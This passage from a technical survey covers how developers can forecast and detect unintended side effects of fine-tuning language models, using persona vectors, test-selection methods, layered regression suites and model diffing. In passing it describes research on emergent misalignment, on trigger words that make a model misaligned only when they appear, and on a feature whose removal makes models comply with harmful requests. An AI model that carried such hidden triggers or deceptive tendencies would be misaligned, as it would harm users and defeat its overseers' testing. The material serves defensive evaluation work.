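*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to screen training data with the vector v. For each example, a developer measures how far the activations shift from the old model's own in the direction of v. Examples with a large shift are likely to strengthen the trait, and some of them get past ordinary content filters.

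Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how well such vectors predict side effects in general in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values, such as honesty and consideration for third parties, from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained copies of four open models, each to follow one of 49 of these values, then gave them scenarios in which two values conflict. They scored the effect of training on one value on a model's support for another as a fraction of the largest possible change in that direction. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent scored 0.5, and a fall from 60 to 30 per cent scored −0.5.

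The researchers then checked whether values with similar representations in the old model had large effects on each other. The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45, which would account for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05. A developer who guesses from the names of two values whether training on one will affect the other would therefore do little better than chance. No measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and side effects are not. For example, training for empathy might weaken honesty even if training for honesty doesn't weaken empathy.

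Persona vectors gave nearly the same map of the values in every model, with an average correlation of 0.84 between maps. A developer who cannot access the internals of a commercial model might therefore learn something about it from an open one, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their method also ranks side effects but does not predict their size.

All these methods need a list of behaviours to ask about. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) generate this list from the training data. Their method applies to preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, the tool used to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o, to identify features that are significantly more common in one kind of answer than the other, and show these to the developer as things the model might learn. With Dolci's preference data,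 this led them to a regression in which the trained model was easier to trick into harmful answers than the version before it. The list contains suggestions rather than probabilities, so a developer can use it to decide which new tests to write but not which old ones to skip. *TuneAhead* (2026) gives numerical forecasts from dataset statistics and short trial runs, but only of how well fine-tuning will perform, and it comes with a warning against using it as a safety filter.

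### Predicting which prompts will shift

A developer who knows that a model will become more reckless still has to choose test questions that would show it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the model's activations before fine-tuning can help with that choice. They averaged the activations for the training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 real user questions lay from that average. After fine-tuning on flawed data, the models gave more harmful answers to the questions nearest the average. The mean rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so these were not simply questions that the models already answered badly.

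The figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which hide much of the variation, and from whichever layer gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. With the three advice datasets, the nearest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, so distance may partly measure how much room a question leaves for a harmful answer. Askin and colleagues had found that this room matters in itself. Distance also failed to predict how misalignment would change when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it. A more elaborate measure predicted these changes better, but it uses scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned.

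The format of the training data affects misalignment, as does its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different trained models. In one open model, Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). A detector based on a single "misalignment" direction could therefore miss a dataset in another format.

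Zhang and colleagues predicted the harmlessness score that a model's answer to each question would receive after training. They fitted a formula to these scores, using 150 numbers that summarised the old model's activations on each question. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation in scores. It cut the typical error from about 25 points on a 100-point scale to between 16 and 21, so a single prediction can still be badly wrong. Fitting it also requires a trained model's scores on some of the questions. The formula could therefore help a tester who has run part of a large test choose what to run next, but the tester would still have to run the first part.

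Their measure of overlap, which needs no such scores, is the share of a test question's activations that lies along the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations, all measured in the old model. The more a question overlapped with the training prompts, the more its activations later shifted in the same way as theirs. At a middle layer this relationship explained 84 per cent of the variation, compared with 3 per cent for random directions, but at the last layer it explained only 26 per cent. Overlap predicts how the activations will move, which is quite different from predicting a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only fine-tuning with adapters, and these measurements come from a single family of models.

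### Naming a side effect and judging its size

GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a good forecaster in one study but no better than chance in another. In 86 per cent of the trials run by Ye and colleagues, it named a behaviour that the data caused, while human researchers did so in 63 per cent. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, it was right 48.8 per cent of the time on a version with equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

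The most likely reason is that the two tasks are different. Every dataset in Ye and colleagues' test caused at least one of the listed behaviours, and the average dataset caused half of them, so the test did not require telling harmful datasets from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' task is to predict whether one named behaviour will rise beyond a threshold, and usually it does not.

Suppose a dataset raises sycophancy by 3 percentage points and deception by 1.2, and the threshold for both is 1.5. A forecaster can pick sycophancy as the most likely side effect without estimating any numbers, but to judge whether deception will reach the threshold, they must work out that its rise will fall short. The threshold also differs between models, and the prompt doesn't state it because finding it takes extra training runs.

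The breakdown by dataset fits this explanation. When the dataset is fixed, ranking the cases by base rate alone gives an AUROC of 0.82, so identifying the likelier behaviours is the easier part of the task. But nobody has given both tasks to the same models on the same datasets. The two studies also differ in the length of their datasets and in how they measured behaviour, which may account for some of the gap.

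### A short history of past changes

Facebook's system had a long record of past changes to learn from, but the forecaster that Chen and colleagues built had only 2,336 cases. These come from 154 fine-tuning runs on 20 datasets, so the number of distinct changes is closer to 20. The forecaster's accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 cases, which suggests that more results from the same datasets would add little. The collection from Ye and colleagues is much more varied, but for most of its datasets it records only the behaviour that the dataset was meant to cause.

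With so little history, a simple formula worked best on unfamiliar models. On the stronger models held back for the test, it reached an AUROC of 0.79, while more flexible methods, including boosted decision trees like Facebook's, scored between 0.74 and 0.77. The flexible methods did better on new datasets when the models were familiar, with an AUROC of up to 0.95 against 0.92 for the formula.

Forecasts therefore transfer to somewhat stronger models and to new data, but how well depends on the particular models and data. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The five test models were weaker than the leading models that made the forecasts, so nobody knows whether the method works on a developer's most advanced system. The benchmark also doesn't include reinforcement learning or large datasets.

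A developer could also produce results to forecast from by first fine-tuning a small, cheap model on the new dataset. Leading models forecast much better when given examples of how weaker models had changed after the same training, and most of the improvement came from the first example. Side effects often carry over between models, as most of those in Ye and colleagues' collection did. But in the forecasting benchmark, up to 40 per cent of the variation in outcomes came from particular combinations of model and dataset, and a trial on another model could miss these effects.

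### When a forecast justifies skipping a test

Suppose a test costs c to run and would detect a regression with probability d if there was one. If releasing the regression would cost L, and the forecast probability of a regression is p, skipping the test saves money on average only if

p < c / (d × L)

Suppose a test costs $50 and detects 80 per cent of regressions. If a missed regression would cost $20,000 in refunds and repairs, the developer should skip the test only when the forecast probability of a regression is below 0.31 per cent. The 2 per cent forecast from the earlier example is more than six times that limit, so the developer should run the test. If a missed regression would cost only $1,000, the limit rises to 6.25 per cent and the developer can skip the test.

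The same reasoning works for a whole suite. The table assumes 100 such tests, with 22 real regressions among them, and a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80. It also assumes that the forecaster's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for behaviours that regress and one for the rest, because the AUROC alone does not determine how many tests a developer can skip.

| Regressions whose tests the developer still runs | Tests skipped | Regressions skipped | Skipping saves money if each missed regression costs less than |
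|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39 | 2.2 | $1,100 |
| 95% | 27 | 1.1 | $1,500 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.2 | $2,900 |

A developer using this forecaster would have to run 73 per cent of the tests to catch 95 per cent of failures, whereas Facebook's system caught that share by running about a third of the dependent tests. Even if the developer missed only 1 per cent of regressions, skipping tests would lose money whenever a missed regression cost more than about 58 times as much as a test. A model that wrongly reassures people about chest pain could easily cost far more than that.

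If the developer runs the full suite before release, as Facebook did, a regression that the daily tests miss causes only a delay and perhaps a repeated training run. If that costs $1,000, skipping 39 of the 100 tests during development about breaks even. These savings apply only to behaviours that already have a test, since the forecaster gives probabilities only for its 16 failure modes.

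## Choosing which evaluations to rerun and what they must cover

A developer needs to know what a test suite covers before skipping any of its tests. Software engineers have a standard measure of coverage, but it does not work for language models, and there is no agreed replacement.

### Coverage in a program and in a network

In software, coverage is the share of a program that its tests run. Suppose the shop's `delivery` function has 20 statements, and tests 3 and 4 together run 16 of them. The statement coverage is 80 per cent, and the four statements that no test runs handle parcels above 20 kilograms. Branch coverage is stricter, because it counts both outcomes of every "if". Full coverage does not prove that the code is right, but a gap in coverage shows the programmer where a test is missing.

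The same measure is useless for a language model. The software repeats the same matrix calculations for every token, so a single question about knitting runs nearly all of the code and, in a dense network, uses almost all the weights. Coverage would be close to 100 per cent after that one test, even though the model's answers about chest pain had not been tested.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed an alternative called neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold on at least one test. Other researchers then built tools that generated inputs to raise it. But *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that test sets generated to raise neuron coverage tended to expose fewer faults and contain inputs that were less natural. One likely reason is that a neuron's effect depends on which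 others are active, so a neuron that was active during a hotel description may do something quite different during a question about chest pain.

The idea is still used to shorten benchmarks. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *EffiEval*, count a neuron as activated when it contributes strongly to a token that the model writes. They pick the question that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the question that activates the most new ones. With 5 per cent of the questions, the shortened benchmarks ranked 17 models in nearly the same order as the full ones. The average rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was above 0.9, which means that at least 95 per cent of model pairs were in the same order on both. On three of the four benchmarks, though, 100 random questions did nearly as well as 100 chosen this way.

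Preserving a ranking is also a different goal from finding a regression. Wang and colleagues want questions to be chosen independently of how well models perform, and they warn that picking the questions on which models differ most would bias the evaluation. But someone comparing two versions of one model wants the questions on which the versions differ.

### Requests, contexts and faults

Ordinary software testing has other ways to organise coverage. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, name three that have no established equivalent for language models:

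- Equivalence partitioning divides inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and tests one from each group.
- Boundary value analysis tests either side of a limit, such as orders of £49.99 and £50 where free postage begins.
- Mutation testing plants small errors in the code and counts how many the tests catch.

The first two depend on knowing where the program's behaviour changes. If a £60 order gets free postage, a £70 order will too, because both follow the same branch of the code. But a model that answers well about chest pain may still answer badly about a numb arm.

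Mutation testing is easier to adapt. A developer could fine-tune copies of the model on data known to cause harm and check whether the test suite detects the changes. If it misses any, it has a gap, even if nobody can say what full coverage would be. EMERGE in effect did this with the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment, and they missed the changes caused by two of the flawed datasets.

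A practical substitute for code coverage is a list of the combinations of request, context and fault that the tests check. Context matters because the same question can get a safe answer in one format and a harmful one in another. Betley and colleagues put their eight questions to models trained on insecure code in three ways: as ordinary questions, with a system instruction to answer in JSON (a structured data format), and with a requirement to write the answer as Python strings. Both special formats significantly increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers. The Python format increased it in every model they had trained on insecure code, including models that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions and would have passed a test that used only those.

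The system prompt can matter as much, as the wolf experiments showed. The unwanted behaviour can even depend on a single word. Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when the user's message contains a particular trigger. If one request in 50,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 2 per cent chance of including it, but a service that handles a million requests a day would receive about 20 that do.

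Testing 400 questions with every combination of four answer formats and three system prompts takes 4,800 answers, even with only one answer per combination. The formats and prompts in the fine-tuning data are the best place to start, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when the answer format was closer to that of the training examples.

Changes that each look harmless can cause harm when combined, as OpenAI suspected happened with its sycophantic update, so testing each dataset separately is not enough.

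### Estimating a score from fewer tests

Most research on cheaper evaluation tries to estimate a full benchmark score from part of the benchmark. The savings are largest for agents, which may take dozens of steps on each task. One run through the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified used between 335 million and 945 million tokens, according to Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*. Their method chooses tasks using records of what the agent did in earlier runs:

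1. Run the whole benchmark on at least one earlier version of the agent, and preferably three.
2. Group the tasks by how many of those versions solved them.
3. Remove words from the records that reveal the result, such as "passed", and convert each record into a list of numbers that represents its content.
4. In each group, pick the tasks whose lists lie closest to the group's average, in proportion to the size of the group.
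5. Run the next version on those tasks only, and take its success rate as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

Running a tenth of the tasks would have cut the total for six runs of one agent, with different models and settings, from 3.44 billion tokens to about 345 million. The new method's estimate of the success rate was typically off by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the best method that drew tasks at random within the groups. Its largest error was about 9 points, whereas one random draw in 20 was off by at least 16. One random set of 12 tasks gave a success rate of 100 per cent when the true rate was 43 per cent and the new method's estimate was 42 per cent.

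Ayyad and colleagues present this as regression testing, but they measured the error in the estimated success rate and do not report how many regressions the smaller suite would catch. A rough calculation suggests it would miss many. Suppose an update breaks ten of the 500 tasks and fixes ten others. The success rate stays the same, so even a perfect estimate would show no problem. If the selection is unrelated to which tasks broke, a subset of 50 has about a 35 per cent chance of containing none of the ten. On average it would contain one, and the developer would still have to work out whether that failure was due to chance.

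An overall decline is hard to see as well. If the score falls from 60 to 55 per cent, an error of up to 9 points could put the new estimate anywhere from 46 to 64. Some of that error should cancel if both versions attempt the same tasks. The method is also designed to pick typical tasks, and Ayyad and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unusual failures in a new agent. For larger changes to an agent, they suggest a variant that reserves about a tenth of the selection for the most unusual tasks.

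A rival method starts from the results on each question instead of records of the work. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, look for questions whose results say a lot about the total score and little about each other. They measure this with mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Let X be the result on one question and Y the total score, both across a set of earlier models. The method starts with the question that has the highest I(X, Y). It then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of I(X, Y) to its average mutual information with the questions already chosen. A regression formula turns the results on the chosen questions into a predicted total. Given results from 30 earlier models, this predicted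 scores on right-or-wrong benchmarks more accurately than the other methods tested, and it also ranked models better.

The formula shows why such a selection is poorly suited to finding regressions. If all 30 earlier models answered a question correctly, there was no uncertainty about the result, so H(X) and I(X, Y) are both zero, and including the question would not help to predict the total. But if the next version gets that question wrong, that is one of the clearest signs of a regression. Many of the most important safety questions are of this kind, because every acceptable model should answer them properly. Bowyer and colleagues found that their method favours questions of medium difficulty, and they advise against using it on models much better or worse than those it learned from.

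### When old correlations stop holding

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, chooses whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The starting point is a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. These scores are highly correlated, because a weak model tends to do badly on everything. The recommended method, facility location, picks a set A of benchmarks that makes this sum as large as possible:

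F(A) = Σ max r⁺(i, j)

For each benchmark j in the table, the function takes the highest correlation between j and any benchmark i in A, counting negative correlations as zero, then sums these values over every j. The function is submodular, meaning that a new benchmark adds less the more the set already contains. Picking the best addition at each step is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the highest possible sum.

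On the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, five chosen subjects accounted for 91.9 per cent of the variation in the other scores, only slightly more than the 89.0 per cent for five random subjects. Smola also chose benchmarks without considering a whole group, such as one type of task, and tested how well they predicted that group. They did no better than random benchmarks on four of six score tables and slightly better on the other two, where one general ability seemed to link all the groups. This is the paper's most relevant result for a developer worried about side effects, because an unforeseen side effect is by definition missing from the table.

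Even a benchmark that is in the table can be misleading after fine-tuning. Suppose biology and chemistry scores both average 60 across earlier models, with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.95. A model scores 70 on both. Narrow fine-tuning then damages only its chemistry, which falls to 50. If the developer reruns biology alone and gets 70 again, the predicted chemistry score is

60 + 0.95 × (70 − 60) = 69.5

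The prediction misses nearly all of the 20-point fall. The correlation came from comparing different models, most of which were good at both subjects or bad at both, but fine-tuning can change a model's ability in one subject without changing the other. A stronger correlation would make the developer more confident in the wrong prediction.

These methods are still useful for tracking general ability during training, when a developer wants a rough score for each of dozens of saved versions. For regressions, they work best as a quick check between full runs. Ayyad and colleagues suggest running the full suite before each weekly release and the subset for changes made during the week.

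### Rules for when to retest

A large developer also needs a rule for when a changed model requires a full assessment. An August 2025 addendum to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 describes the company's policy at the time, which required a comprehensive assessment of catastrophic risks when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this threshold if its gain on automated tests was equivalent to at least four times as much effective training computation, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4.

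The capability condition makes sense for dangerous abilities, which were the policy's concern, but it would be a poor guide to side effects. Ye and colleagues found that a dataset of 150 examples can cause side effects, but such a small dataset is unlikely to make a model noticeably more capable. The six-month condition covers the gradual build-up of small changes, which the capability condition would miss. Suppose a company releases an update every month, and each raises sycophancy by 0.4 percentage points. If the company compares each version only with the one before and sets its alarm at 1.5 points, the alarm will never go off, although sycophancy will have risen by 2.4 points after six months. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

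In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that relies on risk reports published every three to six months. This schedule does not depend on any capability score, but a regression can still reach users between reports. Neither policy specifies which evaluations a small team should rerun after adding 150 examples.

Chishti and colleagues propose a rule for companies that build products on someone else's model, which the provider may update without notice. The company writes down what its product requires, groups the tests by type of risk, and sets a separate threshold for each group. In their example, generated database code must pass more than 95 per cent of its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and a security check must find no violations. Failing any of these holds up the update, so a gain in one group cannot offset a loss in another.

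Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from model to model, but structured output often broke. For example, one model wrapped its output in extra data, and another added explanations when asked for code alone. The trial is too small to show how common such failures are, and they admit that they set their thresholds by intuition. Even a model that meets a threshold of 100 per cent may sometimes fail, since 100 correct outputs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent.

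### A layered suite for one dataset

Since no single selection rule covers everything, a developer can combine several small sets of tests that fail in different ways. Take the travel company that fine-tunes its assistant on cheerful hotel descriptions, and suppose that the training answers are all in JSON. The company can afford 1,200 answers from each version of the model, and it divides them equally among four layers:

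1. **Fixed high-stakes questions.** These stay the same after every change, whatever the data. They include 30 questions about medical symptoms. They should also include requests that the model ought to refuse, but not only those, because a standard jailbreak benchmark gave no strong sign of emergent misalignment.
2. **Questions near the data.** Sixty ask whether a destination is safe. Others ask for descriptions of flats or used cars, since misalignment tends to spread further within a task than within a subject.
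3. **The same questions in the data's format.** The company takes half the questions from each of the first two layers and asks for the answers in JSON, with the system prompt from the training data.
4. **A random broad sample.** The company draws 300 new requests from recent traffic each time, and a judge model looks for anything wrong with the answers.

The table gives the chance that each layer would show no bad answers for each of five hypothetical faults. It uses the earlier formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, where n counts only relevant questions. The table assumes that one request in 1,000 concerns symptoms, one in 100 concerns the safety of a destination, and one in 100 uses the data's format.

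| Fault | Fixed | Near the data | Data's format | Random | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses serious symptoms in 10% of answers about them | 4% | 100% | 21% | 97% | 0.8% |
| Calls dangerous places safe in 10% of answers about them | 100% | 0.2% | 4% | 74% | under 0.01% |
| Gives harmful advice in 2% of answers, but only in the data's format | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 94% | 0.2% |
| Adds invented hotel reviews to 1% of all replies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
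| Gives harmful advice whenever a message contains one rare word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

On its own, the random sample would almost certainly miss the dismissed symptoms, because it would probably contain no questions about symptoms. The fixed questions would probably catch that fault, but they can't reveal one that appears only in JSON. Shrinking a layer is also riskier than the research on average scores might suggest. If the company kept a representative tenth of the fixed questions, only three would concern symptoms, and that layer's chance of missing the dismissed symptoms would rise from 4 to 73 per cent.

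The first three layers have a 100 per cent chance of missing the invented reviews. The reviews may well appear in those answers, but the company scores the answers only for the faults it had in mind. The 5 per cent chance of a miss in the random sample assumes that the judge recognises every invented review. If it recognises only 80 per cent of them, the chance rises to 9 per cent. Doubling the sample to 600 requests would then bring it below 1 per cent.

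All four layers would miss the rare word, assuming it occurs in one request in 50,000 and in none of the fixed or nearby questions. The company can improve its chances by searching the training data for distinctive phrases, such as a heading that appears on every example, and adding them to questions from the fixed layer, although this would not reveal a trigger missing from the list. Testing 20 phrases with 50 questions each would take 1,000 more answers. If one phrase made 10 per cent of the answers to its questions harmful, the company would have a 0.5 per cent chance of missing it.

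The company also needs the old version's answers to the same questions, which doubles the total to 2,400 answers the first time. Afterwards it can reuse the old version's answers to the fixed questions, as long as the judge and the settings stay the same, but it needs new answers from the old version for each random sample.

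## Comparing the old and new model to find changes nobody listed

A judge that reads the travel company's new answers one at a time can spot an invented hotel review, but it will miss a change that looks acceptable in any single answer. If the model has started to mention beaches in a tenth of its answers about history, no single answer is wrong, and the judge can see the change only by comparing the new answers with the old model's answers to the same questions.

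Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing. They run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, so nobody has to write down the expected output first. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes the usual case, in which several programs implement the same specification. If two of them disagree, at least one has a bug. For example, if the shop had two separately written `delivery` functions that charged £4 and £5 for the same parcel, at least one would be wrong, even if nobody knew which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both could contain the same mistake.

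This suits side effects well, since a tester can find a difference without having a test for it. But a difference between the old and new versions is not necessarily a fault, because the developer meant to change something. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes Testora, a tool that uses the programmer's written description of a change to classify differences as intended or unintended. If the description is "free postage now starts at £40", the total for a £45 order should change, but a refund should not. A developer could do the same with a fine-tuned model by writing down the purpose of the training before looking at any differences. The travel company's purpose was more cheerful hotel descriptions, so more cheerful answers about chest pain would count as unintended.

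Two answers from the same language model differ by chance, so a tester needs a pattern across many answers that distinguishes the new model from the old one.

### Describing a difference and testing it blind

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues automated this search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a large set of prompts, called a prompt bank, and sort it into groups of similar prompts.
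2. Give every prompt to both models, with the same sampling settings.
3. Divide the prompts in each group into two parts. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first part, and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
4. Show a second language model this description and one answer from the other part, without revealing which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.
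5. Test whether the scores separate the two models' answers better than chance, with false-discovery control across all the groups.
6. Have a language model summarise the surviving descriptions as a few themes.

The blind test on new prompts removes descriptions that fit the first 20 pairs only by chance. A description's strength is its AUROC, which here is the probability that the scores correctly order a random answer from each model. Writing and testing a description cost about nine cents on average, or about $18 for 200.

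To check that the method could find a known difference, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt a persona and compared it with a copy without that instruction. They tried 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one group of prompts written for a different persona led to a description of the assigned persona. On average, 65 per cent of the groups did.

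This was a fairly easy test because the researchers picked personas that show clearly in open-ended text, the instruction applied to every answer, and a single match among up to 35 descriptions counted as success. A habit that fine-tuning introduced in one answer in 100 would be much harder to find, since a sample of 20 answers would have only an 18 per cent chance of including it.

### Albania, Harry Potter and the choice of prompts

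Pope and colleagues then studied three real changes to Llama models with seven or eight billion weights. They used three prompt banks: statements designed to reveal personality and values, openings of factual passages for the model to complete, and questions about popular misconceptions. The table shows how many descriptions passed the blind test, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 groups) | Factual completions (50 groups) | Misconceptions (15 groups) |
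|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's written reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

As expected, the reasoning training had the largest effect. The new model worked through problems step by step, which was the aim. The training also had welcome side effects, as the model rejected harmful ideas more consistently and spoke more in favour of human supervision.

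Editing ten facts produced the strangest results. The editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), makes a small change to the weights for each fact and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Yet the edited model often wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union regardless of the prompt, and it routinely described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital, so the content of the edited facts had probably affected the model's output on other subjects. The model also became more likely to justify harm or deception.

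A standard test had shown almost no change in this model. The test measures agreement with a statement using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. Two models can start with the same word and then write very different explanations, so this kind of test can miss a change that any reader of the full answers would notice.

For the third change, other researchers had fine-tuned a model to forget Harry Potter. The personality prompts revealed no side effects, but on factual completions the new model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong roles or wrote something vague. The damage was mild, with an AUROC of at most 0.644, but a tester who had used only the personality prompts would have missed it. The lack of findings on those prompts also shows that the language models did not invent differences in all 135 groups.

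A description that passes the blind test helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. For example, "shorter, vaguer and more willing to deceive" could pass on the difference in length alone. A developer should therefore test the claim about deception separately before treating it as a regression. Pope and colleagues also compared each changed model only with its original, so some of the differences may be benign drift.

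### A planted habit that 1,000 prompts did not reveal

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find what changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways of doing this from the models' answers alone. Both started with 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. In the more elaborate method, a separate model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder, the tool that revealed GPT-4o's toxic persona, is used to find which of the reading model's features are active more often for one version's answers than for the other's.

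Each method produces statements such as "the new model gives shorter answers". Kempf and colleagues checked them on 500 further prompts using two measures. Frequency, f, is the share of answer pairs in which a judge sees the behaviour. Accuracy, a, is how often the judge then attributes it to the expected model. Earlier work had combined these into a single score, which is equivalent to

f × (2a − 1)

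A behaviour that appears in 10 per cent of pairs, and always in the expected model, scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears in every pair, but is in the expected model only 55 per cent of the time, also scores 0.1. A tester looking for regressions would usually care much more about the first.

The two methods did about equally well on both measures. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both found that it had begun to recommend harmful actions. The simpler method found this behaviour in only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4 per cent), but always in the new model. Only the simpler method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Both methods also found undocumented changes between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The simpler method described this as using tables to organise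 information, while the feature-based one reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

Other researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method found this habit. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of those from both the old and the new model, and found the assumption in fewer than 7 per cent of answers from either, with no significant difference. Testing 513 better prompts, chosen from almost 20,000, gave the same result. Yet the new model did make the assumption when asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?" The judge was also inconsistent. It marked one travel article as assuming a female reader but not another, although both included the phrase "especially for women" in advice about modest clothing.

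This search was still useful to a developer. Both methods showed that the Gemma model's answers had become shorter and more repetitive, and the simpler method also showed that the model made up more facts. Nobody had intended these changes, so they are the kind of side effect a regression test should catch.

The biggest numerical differences are not necessarily the most important. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the points in an answer where the two Gemini releases' next-token predictions differed most. Most of these differences were about formatting, such as whether a heading was in bold.

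### Reading the difference in activations

A behaviour that the test prompts fail to bring out may still leave a trace inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. Run the old and new models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, and record the activations at a middle layer.
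2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the results at each position, which gives a difference δ.
3. Insert δ into the model's calculations in a way that makes it predict related words.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the new model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, to exaggerate whatever the training added.

One of the test models had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone. The related words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

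Minder and colleagues tested how useful this information is by giving it to an AI agent and asking the agent to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. The agent could also ask the old and new models a limited number of questions. A second agent saw only the models' ordinary answers and could ask up to 50 questions.

| Information available to the agent | Found the general aim of the training | Found most of the details |
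|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a commercial model. All the examples in a narrow test dataset share a theme, so a model can reduce its loss by always leaning towards it. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the component of the new model's activations along δ with the old model's values. Three models then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting.

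Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents substantially weakened the traces. When the amounts were equal, the agents generally identified no more than the topic. General chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that artificial test models of this kind are poor stand-ins for the models companies release.

The grades also depend mostly on whether an agent works out what the training data was about. This is more useful to an outside auditor who has not seen the data than to the developer, who already knows. The more relevant result for a developer comes from the six models trained on bad advice. The agent reliably detected either the bad data or some abnormal behaviour in three of them without asking any questions.

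### A shared dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes both models with the same list of features. Each feature i has one direction in the old model and another in the new one, and the lengths of these directions show how much each model uses it:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means almost only the new model uses it, so fine-tuning may have added it.

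Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes because they are trained to reconstruct all the activations accurately, and a rare change has very little effect on the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) therefore added a loss term that penalises errors in reconstructing the difference between the models. They reserved 80 per cent of the features for explaining this difference. They also included text written by each model in the training data, because the effects of fine-tuning are most likely to appear in a model's answers.

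The new method found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten test models, while the best older crosscoder did so in six. The researchers checked each feature by adding it to or subtracting it from the model's activations and reading the model's answers. For the cat-loving model, the effects were weak except when the researchers asked directly about favourite animals.

In the models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled harmful answers. Adding it to the original model made that model misaligned too, which fits the persona account. A second feature controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. A tester who found the second feature would have good reason to rerun the refusal tests, even though the training data contained only advice.

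Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a model. All the features reserved for differences had values between 0.49 and 0.51. This is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy because identical models have no differences to misinterpret. A better check would compare two copies, each fine-tuned on harmless data.

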